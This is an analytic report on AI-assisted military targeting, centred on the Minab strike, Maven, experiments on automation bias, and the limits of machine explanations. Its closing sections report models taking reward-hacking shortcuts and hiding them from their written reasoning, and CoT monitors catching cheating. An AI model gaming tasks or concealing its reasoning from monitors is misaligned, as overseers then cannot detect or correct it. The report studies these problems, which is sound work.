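Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that commanders could then use Maven, together with Anthropic's Claude, to list targets of a chosen type and rank them by strategic importance. A target's importance doesn't depend on how recently anyone checked its record. President Trump had made Iran's navy a top priority, so an old entry for a naval building could rank well above a recent entry for a less valuable target. A hurried reader may then mistake a high rank for a sign that the entry is reliable.

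Nobody has published what Maven showed for the school. The mechanism is a plausible account of how an outdated entry could have gone uncorrected. Officials' statements directly support only the first part, that the DIA passed an outdated label to Central Command.

### What officials have said about AI

On 11 March, Admiral Cooper praised AI tools that let American leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". The same day, Barnes and colleagues reported that investigators had examined whether AI was to blame. Officials told them that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which probably resulted from a common human mistake in wartime. The next day, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told a Palantir conference that running targeting from one system was "revolutionary".

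Later accounts are less favourable. In September, Bloomberg reported on the unpublished inquiry, citing officials familiar with its findings. According to Chennamkulath's summary, the officials described outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) adds that, according to Bloomberg, Maven recommended the school site as a target.

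These accounts conflict less than they seem to. In March the officials were explaining how the building got the wrong label, for which people were clearly responsible. Reliance on AI could still help explain why nobody corrected the label before the strike. The March inquiry was less than two weeks old. Both groups of officials may also have had something to protect, since blaming human error shields a platform that the Pentagon made a program of record in March, and blaming the software shields the officers who used it.

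The table covers only claims about the machine's role.

| Claim | Standing | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| US forces used Maven to identify targets and plan strikes in Iran | Established | Stanley, on the record |
| New technology was unlikely to be the cause | Reported by unnamed officials | Barnes and colleagues, March |
| Heavy reliance on AI was one of several failures | Reported by unnamed officials | Bloomberg, relayed by Chennamkulath, September |
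| Maven recommended the site | Reported, second-hand | Bloomberg, relayed by EconoTimes |
| The site was on an AI-generated list that people had not supervised adequately | Reported, second-hand | Klare, citing a preliminary military assessment |
| Maven picked out the site itself, or only displayed a target that people had entered | Unresolved | No published record |
| Claude had some part in this target | Unresolved | Barnes and colleagues write that it helps to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets |
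| Somebody saw how old the entry was, or dismissed a warning | Unresolved | No first-hand account |
| A person examined the target properly before approving it | Unresolved | No published record |

Klare's claim about an AI-generated list would be important if confirmed, but he also writes in the same article that AI's role in the strike is unclear. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. A human very likely did, since the Pentagon's procedures require it, but that does not establish what the person knew.

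*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary, cites Reuters for the claim that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran. Maven therefore probably had some role in the Minab strike. It also supported thousands of other strikes, so its involvement is poor evidence that it caused this error.

The claim that somebody bypassed a warning about old intelligence has the least evidence. O'Connor includes "ignored warnings" among the reported causes but does not identify the warnings or who ignored them. In the closest first-hand account, the US official told the Associated Press that an analyst's discovery never reached the target developers. If so, they could not have ignored it. Dismissing an alert on a screen would have been a different mistake, and no named witness or published document describes an officer doing that.

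### The inquiry

The Pentagon has said very little publicly. In early March, Trump told reporters that the strike "was done by Iran". *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Cooper told a House committee in May that the attack "correlated" with an American strike. In June Trump said that "mistakes are made", but that summer he also told reporters he did not think the United States had done it.

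Central Command was reviewing the findings by the summer, and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, said the report would come out "when the appropriate time is right". The report was still unpublished in late November. The Associated Press contrasts this with the American drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, when the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

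### Bad data, haste, staff cuts and trust

Old data can lead to a strike like this without any AI. Barnes and colleagues compare Minab with the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which killed three people. The CIA, working from outdated maps, had mistaken the embassy for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, the CIA's director, told Congress afterwards that database maintenance was "one of the basic elements of our intelligence effort" and had suffered because his staff were spread thin.

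The comparison shows that people can make this mistake without a machine recommendation, but the bad data could mislead only a process in which nobody looked at the building again. American procedure already called for new images when a record was old, and the changes at the school were visible from space.

Haste may be one reason nobody did. Barnes and colleagues note that information sometimes goes unverified in the opening days of a war, and Steven Feldstein told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review targets. This explanation is weaker for the first day. The base was a fixed site, and the missiles arrived about an hour and a half after the first bombs fell on Tehran, so planners had probably chosen it well before the war began.

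The military could have checked its targets again before striking. If checking a target against new images took an hour, a hundred analysts could have checked the first day's 1,000 targets in ten hours. The DIA and the geospatial agency have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the military's major commands.

Haste is more plausible if the target was added late. According to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), the UN mission found that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and had not verified it adequately. Such a tip could have made the strike urgent. Although mistaken, it would also have seemed more believable because the record wrongly listed the building as military. American officials never replied to the mission's requests for information, so its evidence for what they believed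 must have come from elsewhere. The mission considered the failure to verify the target reckless and the strike a war crime, although Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks it could have said more to make a convincing case.

The third explanation is that the Pentagon had removed many of the people whose job was to prevent such mistakes. Its civilian protection teams helped commanders verify that targets were military and compile no-strike lists of places such as schools and hospitals. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the program also called for mapping where civilians were in real time, and that the Trump administration ended the program in 2025.

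NPR reported that the teams were cut by 90 percent. An official told its reporters that Central Command had only one staffer assigned to this work. At ten minutes per target, that person would have needed 167 hours, or more than four working weeks, to get through the first day's targets. Capacity may have been somewhat greater, because commands were also paying for analysts from their own budgets.

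Hegseth made the cuts against the unanimous advice of his top commanders, according to ProPublica reporting described in WJCT's *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (2026). The Pentagon had asked them about three options for shrinking or abolishing the program, and they rejected all three. ProPublica also reports that the Pentagon's inspector general later called its civilian protection efforts largely "inactive".

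The cuts did not create the false entry. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence from 2024, told the Associated Press that the no-strike list was already known to be out of date while he was there. The analyst may have spotted the school as early as 2019, and nobody corrected the targeting record during the years when the program was growing. But Bryant also said the cuts stopped the center's work on updating the list. The cuts very likely reduced the chance of finding the error in time, though nobody can show that the center would have reviewed the Minab entry before the war.

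Trust in the software is the explanation with the least direct evidence of the four. It could have made the difference only if someone had the chance to check the building and decided not to because of what the system displayed, and no public account describes this happening. The best-supported failure of trust is that Central Command accepted the DIA's label without checking it, as planners had accepted the CIA's in 1999.

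Software may still have made that easier. An officer who receives separate records from several agencies has at least some reason to ask who produced each one and when, but less reason if a single map combines them. Feldstein argues that because machines now do so much of the work of turning intelligence into recommendations, a flaw in their design can have outsized effects.

The best explanation so far is that the strike relied on outdated data that nobody rechecked, and the staff cuts probably made a recheck less likely. Haste may have contributed if a commander was at the site, as reported. Some evidence suggests that AI made things worse, but establishing that would require the inquiry's own records.

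### What Central Command changed

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the platform after the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relies on Bloomberg. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military has added more open-source information and tightened the procedures for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before a strike.

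There is a good case for using AI to check the data, even after a disaster in which officials reportedly relied on it too heavily. People tend to put off the tedious work of comparing thousands of old records with new images, but a program can do it every week. Using more open-source information should also help. Local media had reported the opening of the clinic in Minab, so a search for its location might have been enough to raise a doubt.

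A rough calculation shows what such a check might achieve. If 1 percent of 13,000 planned targets were really civilian sites, and the software flagged 90 percent of those and 5 percent of the rest, it would flag 117 of the 130 civilian sites and about 640 military ones. Only 15 percent of the flags would be right, as on the desert road, but here a wrong flag would take up some of an analyst's time instead of getting someone killed. Over 38 days, analysts would examine about 20 flags a day, which is manageable.

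The other 13 civilian sites would stay on the list, and they might be in more danger than before. Officers who know that the software has checked every target have less reason to check the targets themselves. The software check could also repeat the original mistake if its developers had trained it on labels from the same outdated database.

A more basic limit is that Maven cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. The analyst who identified the school had done what the new software is supposed to do, but the finding did not reach the people who needed it. Unless someone has the duty to act on each flag and the authority to change the record, the next planner may receive the same wrong label. The stricter rule on refreshing planned targets addresses the fault at Minab more directly, because it applies even when no one has noticed a problem. How well it works will depend on whether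 commanders still follow it when they want a thousand targets in a day.

No published tests support these changes, and some defense officials and outside experts told Bloomberg that they still feared deadly errors from old intelligence. People will also need to investigate the flags. By late August the Pentagon was considering whether to restore part of the civilian protection program it had cut.

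## Experiments on how people use machine advice

After the Minab strike, Central Command added software that flags doubtful targets, but a person still decides what to do about each flag. Incidents reveal little about how well people do this, because errors that reviewers catch seldom become public. Experiments can measure it, since the experimenter knows the right answer and controls what the machine recommends.

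People can accept bad advice from a machine, a tendency called automation bias. They can also reject a machine's advice in favour of their own judgement even when the evidence favours the machine, which psychologists call algorithm aversion.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided from an aircraft's visible features whether it belonged to their own country or to an enemy. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. After most answers, a supposed team member made a recommendation, and participants could then change their answer. The instructions described the team member as a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and as either extensively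 tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random, regardless of the description.

Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Random advice about a yes-or-no question contradicts people half the time, so they probably changed their answers in nearly half of the disagreements. They did not consistently prefer machines, since they switched most often for a human when the adviser was well tested and more often for an algorithm when the adviser was still in testing.

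The study's best-known finding is that switching varied with knowledge of AI. Among people advised by the algorithm, the estimated switching rate was 20 percent for those with the least background in AI, rose to 25 percent for those with a little, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the overconfidence of beginners. The rise is plausible, but the fall depends on far fewer people, since three quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 on an index that ran to almost 0.9.

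Switching is also not necessarily a mistake. The average practice score was 2.65 out of 5, barely better than chance, and people who cannot tell the aircraft apart lose nothing by taking advice. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what makes people defer than of how many errors they would let through. The conditions were also very different from those in a command post, because the participants were members of the public looking at pictures and their mistakes had no consequences.

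### The robot that guessed

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much stronger deference. In their first experiment, 135 people took part in a simulated drone campaign after a reminder that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 trials, they saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot gave its opinion, and they answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot described itself as fallible, but nobody told them that it agreed or disagreed at random.

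When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3 percent of the time. Their first answers were right in 72.1 percent of trials, but only 53.8 percent of their final answers were right after a disagreement. When the robot agreed, they almost never changed their answer, and their confidence rose by an average of 16 points on a 100-point scale, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right.

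The published rates imply that they gave up a right answer to follow the robot about 53 percent of the time and a wrong one about 72 percent, so they still had some sense of when they were mistaken. Those who held firm started out more confident than those who gave way (66 against 49 on the same scale). Whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen made no difference, but people who rated it as more intelligent were more likely to follow it.

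"Overtrust" is a slightly harsh word for this, because the participants were unsure of their memory, had no way to check it and never learned whether the robot had been right. Holbrook and colleagues compared robots with other robots rather than with a human adviser, so a confident stranger might have had the same effect. They say they did not design the task to model real military targeting, but the participants, like someone checking a Lavender score, had almost no evidence to weigh against the machine's output.

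### Cadets at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin repeated the aircraft test with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison used only the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could work out the answer from the picture.

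The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, and the civilians in 9.0 percent. These percentages include trials in which the algorithm was right. In trials where its advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians, after adjustment for age, sex, practice score and attitudes to AI.

The cadets seem to have been harder to mislead, but it is less clear why. West Point teaches all of them about AI, and they were more sceptical of it than the civilians, who on balance thought AI more accurate than people. The cadets were also much better at recognising the aircraft, identifying 77 percent correctly when practising, compared with 52 percent for the civilians. Adjusting for practice scores should remove some of that advantage, but it cannot account for any effect of the three years between the surveys,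 during which chatbots became commonplace. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove that training made the difference.

Their figures for the opposite error are harder to accept. They report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of trials and civilians in 45.1 percent, and conclude that both groups were more likely to discount good advice than to accept bad advice. But the number of trials suggests a problem with the count. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and algorithmic advice in four rounds out of nine, one would expect about 524 trials. The study has 516, so the total must include nearly every round with algorithmic advice, even those in which the algorithm agreed with the cadet. A cadet who was right, heard the algorithm agree and kept the same answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. If the cadets did as well as they had in practice,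 about 200 of their 229 recorded rejections were of this kind.

The Vincennes's Aegis system tracked the aircraft correctly but never identified it as an airliner. Kahn and colleagues also cite this case, but they are not quite right that the crew rejected a correct machine identification.

### Trainee officers with a gun

An Australian experiment provides better evidence that people ignore good advice. In 2024, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues gave 81 trainee officers control of a simulated remote weapon (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger approached friendly soldiers, and could click the mouse to shoot. The rules allowed them to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips carried labels like those of object-recognition software, and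 some of these labels were wrong.

Neither right nor wrong labels made a statistically significant difference to the trainees' performance. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees relied on what they could see for themselves, perhaps because the briefing had warned them that labels could be wrong.

However, the trainees' own judgment was not very reliable. If the published estimates come from an ordinary logistic model, then in the clearer version of one scene the trainees made the right decision about 93 percent of the time when the stranger carried a rifle but only about 29 percent of the time when the stranger carried a camera, which means they shot most of the people with cameras. A correct label could have prevented many of these shootings, so ignoring the software was not harmless.

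The sample was small, and correct labels could have raised or lowered the success rate by around ten percentage points. The task was closer to a soldier's job than identifying aircraft in a survey. But it resembled the work of a gunner, who can see the person he is about to shoot, more than that of a commander, who usually works from someone else's description.

### Israeli soldiers and a replica targeting system

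The largest military study is *Black Box Warfare* (2026) by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, who built a replica of a real targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. Its abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion". Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from the software. The gap was widest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and more detailed information eliminated it.

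This experiment is important evidence against the common assumption that soldiers approve whatever a machine proposes. It is still compatible with the testimony about Lavender, because the officers in Gaza were following a procedure, while the people in the experiment could say no without consequences and knew that researchers were watching. Kahn and colleagues make a related point about their own results: an organisation can order its staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. The staff may then approve bad recommendations even if they have no bias of their own.

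The experiment also measured willingness to approve strikes, which is different from the ability to tell good recommendations from bad ones. Reluctance is an error only if the software's information was as good as the officers'. A reviewer who refuses more strikes of every kind will stop some good ones as well as some bad ones. Shereshevsky cautions that the findings come from a single study with clear limitations.

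### What senior officers say they trust

None of these experiments tested senior commanders. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, some of whom will become generals and admirals. In October 2023 they read nine descriptions of an AI-enabled technology in a war against a major power. The descriptions varied at random in nine respects, including the technology's accuracy, its autonomy and the civilian deaths it caused. The officers rated how much they trusted the technology in each description.

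On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most accurate systems and 0.59 for the least accurate. It was 0.68 for systems that shared control with a person and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. Heavy civilian casualties reduced trust the most, to 0.47. International regulation raised trust, but knowing that China or Russia used the technology made no clear difference.

These preferences are sensible, but they don't show how officers would choose without knowing how accurate each system was and how many civilians it would kill. The officers were told both, while commanders want to know them and seldom do. One officer wanted "precision above 95 percent accuracy" before trusting a strike system with no accountable human. Even that would not be enough if real targets were rare, as on the desert road, where most alerts from a good sensor were wrong.

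People's statements about trust may also be a poor guide to their behavior. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical military decisions, nobody advised by a robot reported following it blindly. One participant called it "useful for intel, but I do not particularly trust it for advice". People who agree with a machine tend to give their own reasons for agreeing, and may believe them, so an interview is unlikely to reveal how much the machine influenced them.

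### What moves people from one error to the other

Participants' responses ranged from reversing most contested decisions to ignoring the machine entirely. Much of the difference probably depends on what other information they had. In the robot experiment, participants had only a doubtful memory of a symbol that had vanished, while the Australian trainees could watch the stranger for themselves. The experiments differed in many other ways, but comparisons within them are consistent with this explanation. Horowitz and Kahn found that people who got every practice round right switched 18 percent of the time on the algorithm's advice, while those who got none right switched over 25 percent of the time. Switching also rose by about 3.5 percentage points in the harder rounds.

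If this is right, skill at the task protects people more reliably than knowledge of AI does, but neither helps much if the reviewer cannot see the evidence. Even an expert reviewer who hears only a voice on a phone is in the same position as Holbrook's participants.

Horowitz and Kahn treat earlier research as having established that time pressure increases reliance on machines. Their own harder rounds cannot confirm this, because those rounds combined less time with a more obscured aircraft and always came after the easier ones. The experiments also did not vary workload, such as the number of decisions a person had to make in a shift. Workload matters for Maven because the Army's goals would leave each person little more than a minute per decision. The experiments allowed even less time to look, but for only ten or twelve decisions.

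Telling people how reliable the machine is also influences them, though not equally. The West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6 percent when it was not. The description made little difference to the young civilians. In the full survey of 9,000, it mattered mainly to people who already trusted AI more than average.

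The cadets let a description they could not check influence their judgement. Kahn and colleagues regard this response as good calibration, which it would be if the description were true, but the "extensively tested" adviser's recommendations were guesses too. An officer who hears that a system is 90 percent accurate is in the cadets' position unless he knows who tested it, on what and how long ago.

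People can work out a machine's reliability for themselves if they learn how their decisions turned out. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes earlier experiments in which participants sorted factory products with a machine's help and learned after each decision whether the item was faulty. In such studies, people trust accurate machines more than inaccurate ones. Participants in the aircraft and robot experiments got no such feedback during the test, and people making real targeting decisions often get none either.

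Greater accuracy can make the remaining errors harder to catch. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. The Patriot crews' computer was usually right, whereas the advisers in the aircraft and robot experiments were no better than chance, so these experiments may underestimate how readily people follow a good system when it is wrong.

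### What a review is worth

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 10 percent are wrong. If reviewers catch half of the errors, 50 get through, or 5 percent of all recommendations. If haste makes them catch only one error in ten, 90 get through, or 9 percent. Catching half is a plausible guess for people with little evidence, since Holbrook's participants kept a right answer about 47 percent of the time when the robot objected to it.

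A reviewer who rejects half of all recommendations at random catches half of the errors on average, so the catch rate alone is not enough to judge a review. The table therefore also shows how many correct recommendations reviewers reject. The rates used, 20 percent of correct recommendations for careful reviewers and 2 percent for hasty ones, are invented.

| Review of 1,000 recommendations | Wrong ones approved | Correct ones rejected | Share of approvals that are wrong |
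|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 100 | 0 | 10% |
| Careful: catches half of the errors, rejects 20% of correct advice | 50 | 180 | 6.5% |
| Hasty: catches a tenth of the errors, rejects 2% of correct advice | 90 | 18 | 9.3% |
| Tossing a coin | 50 | 450 | 10% |

By Bayes' rule, review multiplies the odds that a recommendation is wrong by (1 − c)/(1 − r), where c is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers reject and r is the share of correct ones they reject. For the careful reviewers, this factor is 0.5/0.8, which reduces the odds from 1:9 to about 1:14. When c equals r, as with the coin, fewer recommendations are approved but the odds stay the same. These cases cannot be distinguished in a study that reports how often soldiers refuse a machine's recommendations without separating the correct ones from the wrong ones.

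Compared with hasty review, careful review here stops 40 more wrong recommendations but also rejects 162 more correct ones. It is worth doing if approving a wrong recommendation is more than about four times as bad as rejecting a correct one. That seems likely when the mistake would be bombing a family's home, especially since an officer can look again at a rejected target the next day. It may not be true of a missile warning, because a crew that wrongly rejects one may not get another chance.

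People who hurry also review more recommendations. If hasty reviewers handle 5,000 in the time that careful ones need for 1,000, they approve 450 wrong recommendations instead of 50. That is nine times as many errors, although the error rate rises only from 5% to 9%.

A second careful reviewer could reduce the 50 remaining errors to 25, but only if the two reviewers make mistakes independently, which is unlikely when both look at the same map.

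## Explanations from machines and how far they can be trusted

Reviewers catch few errors when they cannot see the evidence, so one remedy is to have the machine show its reasons. Engineers call the methods for doing this explainable AI, or XAI.

Suppose a system gives a flour depot on the edge of a town a score of 0.82 for being a rocket store and recommends a strike. The system's designers could explain the recommendation by linking it to dated sources, highlighting the inputs that affected the score, or adding a reason written by a language model.

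### Three explanations for one warehouse

The links lead to a satellite image from last week that shows heavy trucks, a phone call from two days ago about a delivery, and an informant's report, now fourteen months old, of rockets. The officer in charge can see that only the oldest source mentions rockets, and he can ask for a newer one. But he cannot see how much each source contributed to the score, and the links are useless to him without the clearance to open them.

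In *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making*, Braga, Barbieri and colleagues (2026) propose a system for the Brazilian armed forces in which every recommendation must carry a justification that the officer can trace to its sources. They would measure the share of recommendations with a complete chain of evidence. But a complete chain can still consist of one informant's story that three agencies passed on. The system has no prototype yet, so nobody knows whether officers would check the sources.

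Software often produces the highlighting by hiding parts of the satellite image one at a time and recording how the classifier's score changes. If hiding the trucks cuts the score from 0.82 to 0.35, and hiding the roof cuts it only to 0.80, the display marks the trucks. The officer then knows that the classifier responded to the trucks, but a flour depot needs trucks too. The method can miss both the trucks and a guard post if either alone would be enough for a high score, because hiding just one of them changes the score little.

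*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) describes two related methods. A counterfactual explanation identifies a small change that would alter the result. For instance, the warehouse would have fallen below the threshold with two trucks instead of five. An example-based explanation shows similar cases that led to the same result, such as three known rocket stores with trucks outside. The officer would learn more from three flour depots that also had trucks outside, but a search for cases that support the classifier's answer will not find them.

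A language model might write that heavy trucks and a call about a delivery point indicate a rocket store. This kind of explanation is the easiest to read and, unlike links and highlighting, relates the sources to one another. It is also the hardest to check, because the model can write such a sentence whether or not the trucks and the call affected the score.

### DARPA's explainable AI program

The largest military attempt to develop such methods was a program that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, ran from 2017 to 2021. The motive, according to the Department of Defense's *XAI* (2022), was that autonomous systems would be less effective if they could not explain their decisions to users. DARPA wanted to help people like the officer at the warehouse, including intelligence analysts who receive recommendations from software that searches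 large amounts of data. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe the goal as systems that users can understand and "appropriately trust", which includes distrusting them when they are wrong.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017), a set of slides by the program's manager from its first year, lists six questions that an explanation should help users answer: why the system did something, why it did not do something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, when to trust it and how to correct an error. Highlighted trucks help the officer see why the system did something, but he has more need to know when it fails. An explanation of one case can hardly show that, because he would have to know how the classifier treats flour depots in general.

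Eleven of the program's teams built explainable software, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. According to *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), one critic thought the program simply assumed that researchers could show how an AI system reached its decisions. The program tested its methods on about 12,700 people, though some 10,800 of them took part without a researcher guiding them.

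The results were mixed. Some teams found that training a model to produce explanations also made it more accurate, although DARPA had expected the most accurate models to be the hardest to explain. The psychologists produced a descriptive model of explanation but not the computational one they had hoped to build. DARPA also dropped its plan to test every team on common problems, which let the teams try a wider range of tasks but made their results harder to compare. Its managers concluded that no solution was universal because different users need different explanations.

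*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) reports one of the better results for explanations. People played a custom version of StarCraft II alone, then with AI helpers, and then with the same helpers after software had explained the helpers' behaviour. The explanations improved both the players' understanding of the helpers and their joint performance. The team found no significant improvement without explanations, so practice alone is a less likely cause.

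This is good evidence that explanations can work, but the conditions were favourable. The designers had given the helpers definite strengths and weaknesses, and the players had a strong incentive to learn them. Players of a game also find out how their decisions turned out, while an officer who approves the strike on the warehouse may never learn what was in it.

### More confidence without better decisions

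Later research is less encouraging. Haag combined 27 articles on classification tasks. In experiments with 4,589 participants, people who received AI advice with explanations did better on average than people who worked alone. In experiments with 7,706 participants, they did only slightly better than people who received the advice without explanations, so most of the benefit came from the advice. Even the small benefit of explanations may be an overestimate, because studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

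Explanations can have an average effect near zero even when some help and others harm. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes an experiment in which participants matched academic papers with suitable reviewers. Most of those who saw highlighted passages found them helpful and became more confident, but they made worse decisions. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a review, reports that explanations based on rules or examples often made people rely more on a model's predictions, even when the predictions were wrong. Individual explanations also did not improve performance significantly over a plain confidence score. In another study in the review, with 60 participants, meaningless explanations made it harder for people to see how well the system was performing.

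People may also barely look at explanations. In an online study for *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) were surprised by how little time many participants spent on them. *Why Is the Current XAI Not Meeting the Expectations?*, in Communications of the ACM, warns that people may choose the explanation that best matches what they already believed. On the Vincennes, officers who already expected a fighter would have welcomed a highlighted "F-14" label.

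Measuring trust cannot show whether an explanation is useful or merely persuasive. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose again that a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. Without explanations, reviewers reject 50 percent of the wrong recommendations and 20 percent of the correct ones. Persuasive explanations make every recommendation more convincing, so reviewers reject only 30 percent of the wrong ones and 10 percent of the correct ones. Informative explanations help reviewers tell wrong recommendations from correct ones, so they reject 70 percent of the wrong ones and 10 percent of the correct ones.

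| Explanation | Recommendations approved | Wrong ones approved | Right decisions in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 770 | 50 | 770 |
| Persuasive | 880 | 70 | 840 |
| Informative | 840 | 30 | 880 |

The persuasive explanation looks best when judged by how often people accept the advice. It also raises the number of right decisions from 770 to 840, because people agree with the system more often and the system is usually right. But it leads to 20 more wrong strikes. Many studies report only overall performance, which could make this explanation look like a success.

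### Why a written reason may not be the cause

Suppose a language model is given the reports on the warehouse and itself classifies the building as a rocket store. The model generates text piece by piece, calculating each piece from all the text before it. If the officer then asks for a reason, the model generates text that fits the question, the reports and the verdict it has already given. It has no log of its earlier calculations to copy from, so the reason may be sensible but have played no part in the verdict.

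Reasoning models write out their steps before they answer. This is better, because the written steps feed into the answer and may help produce it. However, information can also pass through the network from the reports to the answer without appearing in the text. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it captures the underlying reasoning and leaves out nothing significant.

One way to test for faithfulness is to change the input. Suppose the reports include a remark that the colonel is sure the building holds rockets. If deleting the remark changes the verdict to "flour depot", the remark mattered, even if the written reason mentions only trucks. In similar tests in 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and found that models often followed a hint without mentioning it. A headquarters could run the same check on a targeting assistant, but it would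 detect only influences that somebody thought to delete.

Unfaithful reasoning can still be useful. *CoT Monitoring*, a study by OpenAI, found that an OpenAI model often wrote about its plans to cheat on programming tasks. A second model that read this reasoning caught the cheating much more reliably than one that saw only the actions and results. Written reasoning can thus reveal a problem when it mentions one, but an officer should be much less reassured when it mentions none.

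Training can make a model leave more out of its written reasoning. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) report that Google accidentally applied a training penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning as well. Shortcuts here are tricks that earn a good grade without doing the task properly. A model can avoid such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less.

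During training, Google's Gemini 4 Argon mostly wrote less about the shortcuts it took. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent, while words about shortcuts in its reasoning became 61 percent less frequent. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the number of shortcuts grew in line with the signs of them, every 100 at the start became 126 at the end, and the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46.

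The training run was small and had no part in any production model. The cause is still fairly clear, because in a similar run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate.

The same thing could happen to a targeting assistant without anyone intending it. If reviewers reject recommendations whose reasons mention old informants, and a contractor trains the model to earn more approvals, the model may learn to stop relying on old informants or just to stop mentioning them. The officer at the warehouse would see a neater explanation either way. A date that the database attaches to each source is safer because the language model does not write it.

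Newer models may put less of their reasoning into words. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth", which lets it work partly outside the usual written sequence of steps. Cheng adds that Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling what appears in its reasoning, and that nobody noticed at its release because the test for this did not yet exist.

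### Models that guess

A written reason also depends on facts that the model may lack. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), by the model-comparison firm Artificial Analysis, attributes part of that model's high score to fewer hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact. A model can produce them by guessing when it lacks the answer instead of declining to answer.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a model correctly answers 60 of every 100 questions. If it answers half of the other 40 wrongly and declines the rest, 20 of its 80 answers are false, or a quarter. If it answers only 5 percent of those 40 wrongly and declines the rest, 2 of its 62 answers are false, or about 3 percent.

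A model given the relevant reports may guess less. But a model that fills gaps could easily invent the missing fact about the warehouse, such as what the trucks were carrying, and the officer would read it in the same fluent prose as the rest. Some models invent facts more often than others, so an officer who uses a platform such as Maven should know which model it runs.

### Opacity and responsible command

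Explanations have serious limits, and philosophers disagree about how much commanders need them. Some argue that opacity undermines responsible command. Wood and Rebera (2026) present this case in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, then argue that commanders can often overcome the problem.

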